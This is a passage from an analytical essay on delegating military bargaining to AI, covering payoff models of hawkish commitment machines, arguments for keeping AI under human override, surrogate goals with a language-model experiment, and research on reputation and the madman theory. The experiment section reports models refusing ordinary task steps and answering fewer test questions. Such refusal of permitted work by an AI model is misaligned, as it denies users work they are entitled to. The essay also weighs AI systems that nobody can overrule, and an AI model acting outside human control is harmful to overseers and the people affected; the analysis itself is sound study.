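Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Either can deploy a machine that demands all of it, and each commitment holds 90% of the time. If only one commitment holds, the state that made it gets everything. If both hold, neither state gets anything, and if neither holds, they split the 100 equally.

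| | Rival fields a machine | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Field a machine | 9.5 | 95 |
| Do not | 5 | 50 |

Each state does better by fielding a machine, whatever the other does. But when both field one, each expects 9.5 instead of 50, and they fail to reach agreement 81% of the time.

Other models are less bleak. Baliga and Sjöström find that conflict can be rare, even with irrevocable commitments, when states differ in how much they would lose from a challenge and keep that information private. In their numerical example, each state has a 20% chance of challenging in a single round, so the chance of a clash is only 4%. In a later model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, commitments weaken over time and the two sides always agree eventually, although the delay leaves them worse off. This route to agreement would disappear if a machine's makers designed it never to abandon its commitments.

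### When one side binds itself first

Defenders of hawkish delegation can reply that one side may commit first and the other yield, as in Jackson and Morelli's model. Baliga and Sjöström describe the division of Europe after the Second World War in much this way. The Soviet Union occupied Eastern Europe, American troops were stationed in Western Europe, and each side left the other's half alone. During the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev conceded to an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to either country, but added, "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

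The reply holds if the second state learns of the commitment while it can still adapt and yielding leaves it better off than fighting would. In the earlier example with a bias of 2.5, the second state pays because that leaves it with 92 instead of 90, and the first ends up with 108.

If the countries choose simultaneously and neither knows which will yield, in one equilibrium each appoints the hawk 80% of the time. War occurs 64% of the time, and each country's expected payoff is 93.6, less than the 100 it would get if both kept unbiased leaders.

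Racing to be first does not solve the problem. If the two countries are equally likely to win but there is a 20% chance that they tie and go to war, each can expect 98. Even if ties never happened, each would expect only 100, because whatever the first country gains the second one loses. Only a country more likely than its rival to be first can expect to gain, and a close race makes a tie more likely. Two governments could update the software in their existing weapons in the same week without either noticing, whereas they can see troops crossing a border.

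## The case for AI that is obedient and cautious

In models of hawkish delegation, a government hands over a decision if doing so gets it a better bargain. But many specialists in military AI expect governments to insist on machines they can stop. These governments could still make credible threats, because a machine can be certain to respond to one particular act without being hawkish in general.

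### Why leaders want to keep control

In a crisis, a leader may want to call off an attack because the warning was false, offer to halt it in return for a concession, or settle for less than he first demanded. He can't do any of these if he has handed the decision to a machine he cannot overrule. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that some predictions of nuclear danger from AI contradict "the desire of leaders to avoid tying their hands". He and Schwartz earlier argued in *Out of the Loop* that automation makes a threat more believable. The two arguments are compatible, since a leader may think an automated threat would work and still not want it to bind him.

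Commanders have their own reasons for caution. According to Horowitz, they want full control of their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction. An algorithm that detects nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated ones, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. Such systems are hard to validate, which is a major obstacle to their adoption in the American military. In 2016, when the US Air Force was developing the B-21 bomber, the head of its Global Strike Command, Robin Rand, said he expected the aircraft to have a crew. "I like the man in the loop," he said, particularly for nuclear missions.

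Autocrats may be even more reluctant to let a machine decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives the example of China, where only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. Horowitz is less sure about autocracies, because they often distrust their own armed forces and might use algorithms to centralize control. But an autocrat who feared his officers would want an obedient machine rather than a hawkish one.

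Machines are harder to control when they fight faster. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, raised the possibility of a "flash war" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, comparing it to the flash crashes that automated trading has caused in stock markets, where people cannot step in within milliseconds. CNAS (2026), the think tank where he works, argued that the United States must adopt AI faster and also keep it under human control. Lieutenant General Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wants only human leaders to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, a principle that the American and Chinese presidents endorsed in 2024.

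Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees the loss of control as a problem for deterrence itself. Autonomy may make a threat more credible if the state can signal it to the rival, but may destroy the assurance if the state cannot easily reverse the decision, or if the rival doubts that it can. Speed has the same two effects, since the state may be unable to halt a punishment that comes too fast for the rival to block.

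Supporters of commitment can reply that rivals exploit a leader's wish to keep his options open. Schelling's driver would also rather keep his steering wheel, even though throwing it away can make the other driver swerve. The preference for control is therefore better evidence of what most governments will do than of what would serve them best.

A state whose threats are already believable can be cautious with AI and still deter attack. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the fewer risks it will take with AI. A vulnerable nuclear power such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. He acknowledges that Russia is a large exception to his claim that states will avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2018 its president described an unmanned underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, though observers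 disagree about whether it exists. Horowitz also says there is too little evidence so far to settle how AI will affect nuclear risk.

A person left in charge of a machine may defer to it instead of using his own judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned, but an officer with more faith in the machine might have passed the warning on. Horowitz reports that he and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI were overconfident in it. The operators of an obedient machine therefore need to know how it can fail.

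### One declared threat

A state can bind itself to carry out one threat while keeping control of everything else. Suppose it announces that a machine will strike if the rival attacks a particular island, and that nobody can cancel the strike. In all other circumstances the machine waits for orders. The table compares this narrow delegate with a hawkish one, using made-up percentages.

| Situation | How often it arises if the rival does not attack | Narrow delegate strikes | Hawkish delegate strikes |
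|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks the island | – | 90% | 90% |
| Ambiguous signal, such as a launch that only one sensor reports | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Accident, such as a rival drone that strays off course | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| The rival complies and nothing else happens | 70% | 0% | 10% |

If the rival does not attack, the narrow delegate still strikes it 1% of the time, because the signal is ambiguous in 20% of cases and the delegate strikes in 5% of those. The hawk strikes 20% of the time: 10% because of ambiguous signals, 3% because of accidents and 7% for no particular reason.

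Suppose a strike costs the rival 100 and taking the island is worth 80 to it. The rival expects to lose 10 by attacking (80 − 90), whichever delegate it faces. If it holds back, it expects to lose 1 against the narrow delegate but 20 against the hawk. The narrow delegate therefore deters the attack and the hawk provokes it, although both are equally likely to retaliate. To deter as wide a range of attacks as the narrow delegate, the hawk would have to be 19 percentage points more likely to retaliate.

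These figures are based on the assumption that the hawk sometimes strikes a rival that has complied. A hawk that never did so would deter just as well as the narrow delegate. But a hawkish AI gives less weight to the harm war does, so it will strike on weaker evidence of an attack.

A narrow threat can also win concessions. In Jackson and Morelli's fifth example, the leader with a bias of 2.5 could not get the 8 he demanded without an enforceable treaty, because he would have attacked even after receiving it. A machine whose only instruction was to attack unless it received 8 would not attack if the rival paid. The rival would therefore pay, since it would keep 92 instead of the 90 it could expect from a war.

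However, this assurance holds only if the machine's owner cannot change the instruction. If officials could demand another 8 the following year, the rival would have to trust the officials as well as the machine. The state must therefore give up its override to make the promise credible, just as it must for the threat.

### Attacks that no rule foresaw

No list of conditions covers every attack, so a rival that knows the rule can choose one that doesn't trigger it, such as landing armed men from fishing boats instead of warships. Schelling's commander "of known motivation" leaves no such gap, because the rival expects him to respond to anything he considers an attack.

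Suppose the disguised landing is worth 40 to the rival and the hawk would respond to it 70% of the time. If the rival faces the hawk, it expects to lose 30 by landing and 20 by holding back, so it holds back. The rival would land and gain 40 if it faced a narrow delegate that ignores fishing boats.

But the state still has a leader, who can respond to the fishing boats himself. If the rival thinks he is more than 41% likely to respond with equal force, it will hold back. The hawkish AI is useful only if the leader seems less resolute than that, and even then the state must accept the wars that the AI starts by mistake.

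Recognizing a new kind of attack also takes judgement, which a machine can have without being hawkish. An AI with orders to resist any armed seizure of the island might recognize the men in the boats as soldiers and still give full weight to the harm a war would do. The rival would find this AI harder to predict than a fixed list, but the same is true of a hawkish AI, which also has to work out what is happening before it can respond.

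A known motivation can also fail in unforeseen cases. In Jackson and Morelli's sixth example, the leader with a bias of 3 went to war when the spoils turned out to be large. A machine with a fixed demand of 9 would have obtained it whether the winner took 40% or 60% of the loser's wealth, because war would have cost the rival's citizens 10 on average either way. The machine's country would have ended up with 109, while the hawkish leader's country averages 108 even when the chance of the larger share is only 10%.

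A fixed demand can also be too high. If fighting destroyed only 5% of each country's wealth instead of 10%, the rival would pay no more than 5, and the machine that demanded 9 would go to war. The leader with a bias of 3 would go to war too, since he would demand about 11.7 when the winner takes 40%. An official with the power to lower the demand could avoid the war, but a rival that knew this might refuse to pay 9 even when it could afford to.

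### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that gives threateners something harmless to target. It doesn't stop threats, but it reduces the damage if they are carried out. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, credits the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld with first suggesting the idea to him. In Baumann's example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money, so Alice changes her goals to also care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses, Bob makes the sphere rather than killing her. People would struggle to change their goals this way, but programmers might be able to build such a goal into an AI.

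A state might similarly train its AI to treat a missile fired into an empty stretch of sea as if it had hit a port. Suppose a rival demands something worth 10, the AI gives in 90% of the time, and the rival always carries out its threat when the AI refuses. If the rival threatens to destroy the port, which would be a loss of 100, the state loses 19 on average, 9 in concessions and 10 in damage. If the rival threatens to hit the sea instead, the state loses only the 9 in concessions.

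The rival has no reason to object to the harmless threat as long as it is as easy to make as the original and works as often. Baumann calls such a change "threatener-neutral". If the harmless threat were easier to make, rivals would make more threats. If the change meant rivals gained less from threats, they might punish the state to discourage the change, and they would aim the punishment at something the state really valued. An AI that never gave in to threats could provoke the same reaction.

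Neutrality is hard to achieve because the two sides know different things. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers a threatener who alone knows how much carrying out each threat would harm them. For example, third parties might impose sanctions for bombing a port but not for firing into the sea.

The surrogate goal should also make no difference when nobody is making a threat, which is why Baumann chose a kind of sphere that hardly ever occurs naturally. The AI could also disregard these spheres unless someone made them to carry out a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade. The harmless target must be separate from everything the owner values, or a rival could threaten both with a single act.

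### Making a clash less costly without deciding who yields

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described surrogate goals as one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one side better off and neither worse off. It is safe if this is true however the two sides would otherwise have played the game. So the two sides do not have to agree on which of them would have backed down, which each has a reason to bluff about.

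*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this could work in the game of chicken. In its version, player 2 has a third option, to concede, which is worth 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2. Player 2 would never normally choose it, because he always gets more by swerving. The players agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and commit in advance to what will follow from their answers. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

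| What the players write | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they use a lottery in which they actually collide 5 times in 12 and both swerve otherwise. Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. A player who expected to win the original game can therefore accept the new one, and a clash does much less harm.

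Two states with hawkish machines might accept such an arrangement because neither would have to make its machine less hawkish. But they would have to commit jointly, and each would have to trust the other to pay. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) proposes a version for programs that can respond to each other. If the programs' ordinary choices would produce a wasteful clash and both programs allow "renegotiation", they switch to an outcome that is better for both sides.

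### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give AI agents a surrogate goal of preventing threateners from burning their own money. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the amount that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

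Oesterheld and colleagues wanted an agent to give in to burning threats exactly as often as it had originally given in to ordinary ones. This was hard to test at first, because some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones. They collected 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often a model gave in.

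They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is additional training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to burning threats as it would to ordinary ones. The researchers trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a burning threat, translate it into an ordinary threat and respond to the translation.
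- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The model chose its response in a separate prompt that presented only an ordinary threat, so it could not refuse just because burning money would not hurt its user.

Fine-tuning reproduced the original behaviour best. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method gave usable results for that model in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

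Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but an agent could stop money from burning. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not affect the agent's behavior in these scenarios. The table gives the approximate change in how often agents acted to save the money.

| Method | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
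| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10% |

The three-step method also had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of them, apparently because the model refused more questions. The researchers favoured the three-step method overall.

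These models are now old, and newer ones might follow a simple prompt better. The task was also easier than a real crisis, because the agents could only give in or refuse, and every burning threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent. A government facing a threat to a port could also move its ships or strengthen its air defences, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat against an empty sea would be. The experiment also did not include a rival that could choose its target, so it showed that an agent can respond to harmless threats much as it does to harmful ones, but not that threateners would switch to the harmless ones.

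### What a rival would have to believe

A surrogate goal works only if the rival believes that the AI gives the harmless target as much weight as the real one. Even then, the rival has no particular reason to choose the harmless target, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the AI slightly less likely to give in to threats against the real target. But a rival that overlooked the surrogate goal would then threaten the real target, and the AI would be more likely to refuse than before.

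The state also has a reason to cheat, because once rivals threaten the empty sea, it would gain by secretly removing the surrogate goal and ignoring their missiles. A rival that suspected this would go back to threatening the port. Baumann suggests that a rival might be able to check an AI's goals by running a faithful simulation of it. For a military AI, this would face the same obstacles as proving that the AI was hawkish.

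But failing to convince the rival does less harm with a surrogate goal than with a hawkish delegate, where it can lead to war. If the rival is unconvinced, it threatens the port and the AI responds as it would have without the surrogate goal, so Baumann concludes that the state is no worse off.

Surrogate goals help only against harm that a rival would inflict purely to carry out a threat. A rival that bombs a port to keep troops from sailing would gain nothing by firing into the sea instead. Even where surrogate goals apply, a government might struggle to explain to its citizens why it gave up something real to stop a missile from landing in empty water.

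## Whether a record of standing firm deters

A rival that cannot inspect a military AI may judge it by what it did in earlier crises. Governments have long assumed that rivals judge them this way. In 1950 President Truman defended the American intervention in Korea by saying that inaction would invite aggression elsewhere. A 1965 Defense Department memo attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo recount in *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016). If this assumption is right, a hawkish delegate that fights once may win concessions for years; otherwise, it would have to convince its rivals afresh in every crisis.

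### What a rival might conclude from a retreat

A state's reputation for resolve is what others believe about its willingness to risk war, based on its past conduct. Suppose a prime minister withdraws her troops from a disputed valley in winter. A rival might conclude that her country is unwilling to fight, and press both her and her successors. It might conclude that only she is unwilling, and press her while she remains in office. Or it might attribute the withdrawal to the snow and expect her to stand firm in the spring, in which case neither she nor her country gains a reputation from the retreat.

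Schelling and other Cold War theorists thought that if the United States gave way to the Soviet Union in one region, the Soviets would draw broad conclusions and press harder in others. According to *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015), this theory won wide acceptance because its logic was clear and its policy advice was strong, and few people had tested it.

### Why sceptics think a record counts for little

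*Reputation and International Politics* (Mercer, 1996) compares deterrence theory with social psychology in a series of crises before the First World War. Mercer argued that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character, and conduct they like to its circumstances. Observers dislike it when an adversary stands firm, so they call him resolute and may expect him to stand firm again. If he backs down, they are pleased but attribute it to the situation, and don't count on his doing it again. A state can therefore earn a reputation for resolve among its adversaries but will rarely earn one for weakness.

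Allies, by contrast, welcome a protector's firmness, so by Mercer's reasoning they attribute it to circumstances and give the protector no lasting credit. NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, notes that this kind of bias was particularly important to Mercer's argument about extended deterrence, in which a state threatens war to protect someone else.

Mercer also studied the Korean War. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes a passage in which he wrote that leaders did worry about their reputations but that their worries were often mistaken. His example was Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who was certain in 1950 that the country's credibility was at stake.

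Mercer's theory is partly encouraging for a state with a hawkish delegate, since firmness can impress an adversary under it. But he warned that even victory in war may not do so if the adversary badly wants to believe that the state is weak. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* goes further. It draws on how militant Islamists saw American and Soviet interventions since the 1980s to argue that such biases can undercut any reputation for resolve, even when a state has stood firm.

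Daryl Press's *What causes credibility?* (2001) also reached a sceptical conclusion, but from different evidence. It used American and British archives to find out how officials judged Soviet threats during the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, which should have made its threats less believable if past conduct mattered, but they became more believable. Press concluded that officials believe a threat when it serves an important interest and the state has the power to carry it out. Yet the same officials worried constantly about their own reputation. The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”* suggests that leaders may apply this double standard because they assume their opponents are inherently more aggressive.

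In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) also examined the crises of the 1930s. Britain and France had a history of giving way to Germany, but he found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured those two countries, and dismissed the threats once it favoured Germany. On this view, a rival would learn little from a hawkish AI's past battles and would look instead at the weapons the AI controlled and how much the state had at stake.

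### What the sceptics may have missed

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that officials may learn about a rival's interests from its past conduct. If a state gives up an island without a fight, its neighbours may conclude that it doesn't much care about islands. Years later, an official might write only that the state has little interest in the next island. A historian would then count this as evidence that officials judge a rival by its interests rather than its reputation, although the official's opinion came from the earlier retreat.

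They also think historians have been looking at the wrong moment. Once a crisis begins, leaders concentrate on new information, such as troop movements and messages. Their beliefs about past conduct have already helped them decide whether to start it. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister believed that Britain would bargain rather than fight, because it had done so over colonial questions since the Suez crisis of 1956. Anyone who read only the records from after the invasion would find no direct sign of this reasoning. (The reasoning was also wrong, since Britain went to war for the islands. A reputation can influence a rival without being accurate.)

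All research on deterrence faces a related difficulty, the selection problem. When a threat or a reputation deters a challenge, historians have no crisis to study. The crises that do occur involve the challengers who were hardest to deter.

Suppose 100 governments have a grievance against the same state. Eighty are opportunists that will challenge the state only if they expect it to back down. The other 20 care enough about the grievance to challenge the state anyway. The state threatens war in each crisis. This invented example compares the outcomes if the state has a record of backing down and if it has a record of standing firm.

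| | Record of backing down | Record of standing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 100 | 20 |
| Opportunists that give way to the threat | 40 of 80 | None challenge |
| Determined challengers that give way | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Share of threats that succeed | 42% | 20% |

The firm record prevented 80 challenges and made the determined challengers twice as likely to give way, but someone who studied only the crises would think it made threats less effective.

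Governments also try to avoid retreats that they expect to ruin their reputations, so the retreats that do occur may be the least damaging ones. For this reason, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth warn in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018) that historical data will usually understate the harm of backing down.

### What happened to states that backed down

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted peaceful years as well as crises, so as to include cases where no challenge came. For each pair of countries, they checked each year whether one had started a militarized dispute against the other. Their data covered 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001, from threats to wars.

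In the data, a country acquired a bad reputation if it yielded without using force, and a good one if it used force and achieved its aims. The data exclude most other outcomes because observers could read them either way. Egypt, for instance, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but showed great resolve by fighting a stronger enemy. Each reputation counted in full the year after the dispute and faded to nothing over ten years.

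| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not having yielded for ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country had been in | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the challenger it had yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
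| No victory by force for ten years, against a victory last year | 50% higher |

Backing down over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. Rivals therefore seem to use a state's past mostly to predict how it will act in similar disputes. A machine that stood firm in a fishing dispute might do little to deter a nuclear threat.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also tried a score that combined all of a country's recent disputes. A retreat counts as +1, a victory by force as −1 and anything else as 0, and each dispute loses a tenth of its original weight each year. A country that yielded two years ago, reached a stalemate four years ago and won by force five years ago scores (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.16, which indicates a slightly bad reputation. The results were much the same. They also held when the researchers compared each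 pair of countries only with itself over time. But a state may yield because of a temporary weakness that the data do not capture, such as a divided government, and the next challenger may be exploiting that weakness rather than the reputation.

The evidence that retreating hurts a country is stronger than the evidence that fighting helps it. The estimated benefit of a past victory is close to zero unless the researchers adjust for how many disputes a country has been in, because countries that get into many disputes also face more challenges. A hawkish delegate would probably get its state into more disputes, so the adjustment may leave out part of the harm it would do. A victory also shows strength as well as resolve, and the figures don't cover a hawk that fights and loses. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, earlier studies by Paul Huth and his co-authors often found that states that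 had bullied others in past crises did worse in later ones, as did states that had been too conciliatory.

These results concern deterrence rather than compellence. A critic replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks accepted that America's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. A record of fighting may therefore be less useful to a state that wants its hawkish delegate to extract concessions than to one that only wants to be left alone.

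### Whether the state or the leader earns the reputation

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who backed down. Renshon and colleagues asked 1,804 people in the United States to read about a territorial dispute between countries A and B and estimate whether A would back down. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm in earlier crises, whether the same leader had been in charge, how much control the leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger.

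They measured the effect of a reputation as

θ = P(stands firm now | stood firm before) − P(stands firm now | backed down before).

Participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 80% if it had done so before and 35% if it had not, a difference (θ) of 45 percentage points. This difference was about the same whether A was stronger than B, weaker or equally strong, which counts against the idea that people look only at power.

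Both the country and the leader had a reputation. When leaders had complete control of foreign policy, A's record changed the estimates by 28 points if the leader had changed and by 51 if the same leader was still in office, so the leader's own record added a little over 20 points. It added 16 when leaders had very little control. Renshon and colleagues concluded that people give more weight to the record of whoever has more influence over the decision.

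A second experiment used a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, based on a war game. Past firmness raised the estimated chance that Iran would stand firm from 32% to 66%. The leader's own record mattered less here, adding 5 percentage points when he had little influence and 11 when he had a lot. Renshon and colleagues expect leaders and officials to reason similarly, perhaps more carefully, but their participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

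Historical studies disagree about how much a change of leader matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country which had backed down was about as likely to face a challenge whether or not the leader responsible was still in power. Danielle Lupton's 2018 article *Reexamining Reputation for Resolve*, as summarized on Women Also Know Stuff's page *Danielle Lupton, Ph.D*, found more consistent effects for leaders than for states. Leaders who responded to a crisis more violently or severely went significantly longer before the same foreign leader challenged them again. Lupton's result concerns challengers who had faced the leader before, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also counted challenges from countries that had only watched.

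### First impressions

Lupton, in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), argued that new leaders earn reputations separate from those of their predecessors and their states. In her experiments, firm statements had the most influence early on, when participants knew little else about a leader. The statements also created expectations, and leaders who failed to meet them suffered for it. *How Leader-Specific Reputations Form and Change across Repeated Interactions*, a chapter of the book, reports that participants' first impressions strongly predicted their later judgements.

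New leaders inherit some of their state's reputation, however. Another chapter, *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, found that a state's existing reputation and its interest in the dispute consistently influenced how participants judged its leader.

Lupton then examined how Khrushchev judged Eisenhower and Kennedy. Khrushchev assessed the two presidents differently and responded to what each said and did. Kennedy feared that the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and his poor performance at the Vienna summit had made him look weak, and he thought the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba confirmed this.

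Reviewers praised this evidence but questioned how to interpret it. In *Roundtable Review 14-12* (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023), which discusses the book, Brian Blankenship pointed out that a statement's meaning depends on the circumstances in which a leader makes it, so it is hard to separate the effect of the statement from the effect of the circumstances. Kathleen Powers added that adversaries may look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Alexandre Debs thought sceptics could still answer that the situation matters most.

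### A machine's record

All these studies concern governments and human leaders, so any conclusion about AI is an inference. A newly deployed model has no record, but the state deploying it does. In the experiment by Renshon and colleagues, a country's record still mattered after a change of leader, even when the new leader had complete control. Rivals might therefore keep pressing a state known for backing down even after it has put a hawkish AI in charge.

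The AI's owner could announce that it will stand firm, and Lupton's findings suggest that such statements matter most at the beginning. If the AI then held back in its first crisis, the announcement would make the damage to its reputation worse. Rivals may also test the AI themselves. Renshon and colleagues cite research suggesting that rivals are more likely to "test" new leaders. Leaders usually stay in office for years, whereas a government may update its software every few months. If rivals treated each update as a new leader, they might test each one, and a hawkish model would show its resolve by fighting.

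An update may also erase some or all of a model's reputation. Suppose a rival thinks a model is equally likely to be hawkish or cautious. A hawkish model stands firm in 90% of crises and a cautious one in 10%. The rival watches the model in one crisis, and then the government replaces the model with a new version, which either has the same disposition or is again equally likely to be hawkish or cautious.

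| Chance that the new version keeps the old disposition | Expected to stand firm if the old one did | Expected to stand firm if the old one backed down | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 18% | 64 points |
| 50% | 66% | 34% | 32 points |
| 25% | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A state would want rivals to think that its model was essentially unchanged if the model had stood firm in the past, and completely replaced if it had backed down. Rivals know this, so they have little reason to believe either claim without evidence. Renshon and colleagues expect the reputations of individual leaders to matter less in countries where successive leaders have similar preferences. Similarly, a government that always trained its models in the same way might earn one lasting reputation for all of them.

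Copies could share a reputation too. If 1,000 drones run the same model with the same instructions, a rival that watches one of them stand firm learns something about the other 999. The model would build a record much faster than any general could, but a single retreat would also count against every copy. A rival would learn little more from watching ten copies behave alike in the same situation than from watching one, because they share the same program. If two allied states used the same model, one ally's crisis might affect the other's reputation, provided rivals knew about the shared software and thought the two governments had given it similar instructions.

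A machine's record may be harder to interpret than a person's. A rival may suspect a fault when a drone fires and an officer's intervention when it holds fire. The ability to override the model therefore weakens its reputation as well as its commitment, because the rival can't be sure whether it has seen the model's resolve or the officer's. Mercer's theory suggests that a rival would attribute the shot to the machine's character and the restraint to circumstances, but he was describing how people judge other people.

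### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could repeat the experiment by Renshon and colleagues with an AI in charge, varying whether it is the same model that handled the earlier crises, an updated version or an unrelated replacement, and whether officers can overrule it. The participants should include serving officers and diplomats. To study human leaders, historians could search the plans and intelligence assessments that governments wrote before deciding whether to start a crisis, including the plans they abandoned.

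Eventually there may be real incidents to study. Investigators would need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had and who made the decision. They could then compare how often rivals probed a state's defences before and after an update that the rivals knew about. If rivals judge the model by its record, they should probe more often after the update, until the new version has shown what it will do. If they consider only the state's power and interests, an update that leaves both unchanged should not affect how often they probe.

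## Whether hawkish or seemingly irrational leaders get more

Rivals also judge leaders by their temperament. A leader who seems unusually fond of force, or not quite sane, is the nearest human equivalent of a delegate chosen for aggression, so the record of such leaders gives some idea of what a hawkish AI might achieve. A hawk uses force more readily than most politicians but may calculate as carefully as anyone, whereas a leader seems mad if his aims are far outside the normal range or if he seems to act without calculating at all.

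### Two ways to seem mad

According to the madman theory, a leader can get more from his adversaries if they think he is mad. Daniel Ellsberg, later an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made this argument in his 1959 lecture "The Political Uses of Madness". *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) describes Ellsberg's example of a blackmailer who threatens war unless another state gives in. If war would ruin both sides, nobody would believe the threat from a sane man. Ellsberg argued that the blackmailer could make it believable by seeming so unpredictable that he was at least 1% likely to do anything, or by seeming entirely rational but indifferent to the costs of war.

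Even a 1% chance of war matters if war is bad enough. Suppose the target would lose 1,000 in a war. If it refuses an unpredictable blackmailer who is 1% likely to attack, it loses 10 on average, so it should give up something worth 5 but not something worth 50. If the blackmailer doesn't mind war and is 95% likely to attack, the target should give up anything worth less than 950.

Schelling thought it could be rational to choose irrational agents. His examples were a fanatical anarchist and mental patients whose threats to harm themselves are believable enough to get them what they want. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant his lecture as a warning about how America's enemies might behave, and neither he nor Schelling was simply recommending madness to presidents.

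### Nixon's secret alert

Richard Nixon gave the theory its name. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled Nixon saying he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war. In 1969 Nixon also put pressure on the Soviet Union, which armed North Vietnam and which he thought could make Hanoi more cooperative at the Paris peace talks. On 27 September he telephoned his adviser Henry Kissinger, as the two had arranged, during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador. According to *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball 2002), Nixon wanted the ambassador to know that the "train had just left the station".

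Nixon then ordered a secret nuclear alert. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), told the Strategic Air Command to stop its training flights from 13 October. Before the alert ended on 30 October, American forces put nuclear bombers on higher alert and raised the readiness of missile submarines in the Pacific. Warships manoeuvred in the Gulf of Aden, the Sea of Japan and elsewhere. The plans for the final days included flights by nuclear-armed bombers over eastern Alaska.

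The Joint Chiefs wanted the Soviets to notice these actions but not to find them threatening. These aims conflicted, because a signal too mild to cause alarm could hardly suggest that the president might do anything. The timing didn't help either, since anyone in Moscow trying to judge Nixon's freedom to escalate could read about the Moratorium, a protest that opponents of the war held on 15 October. The protest features in the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023), a page about a documentary on the period.

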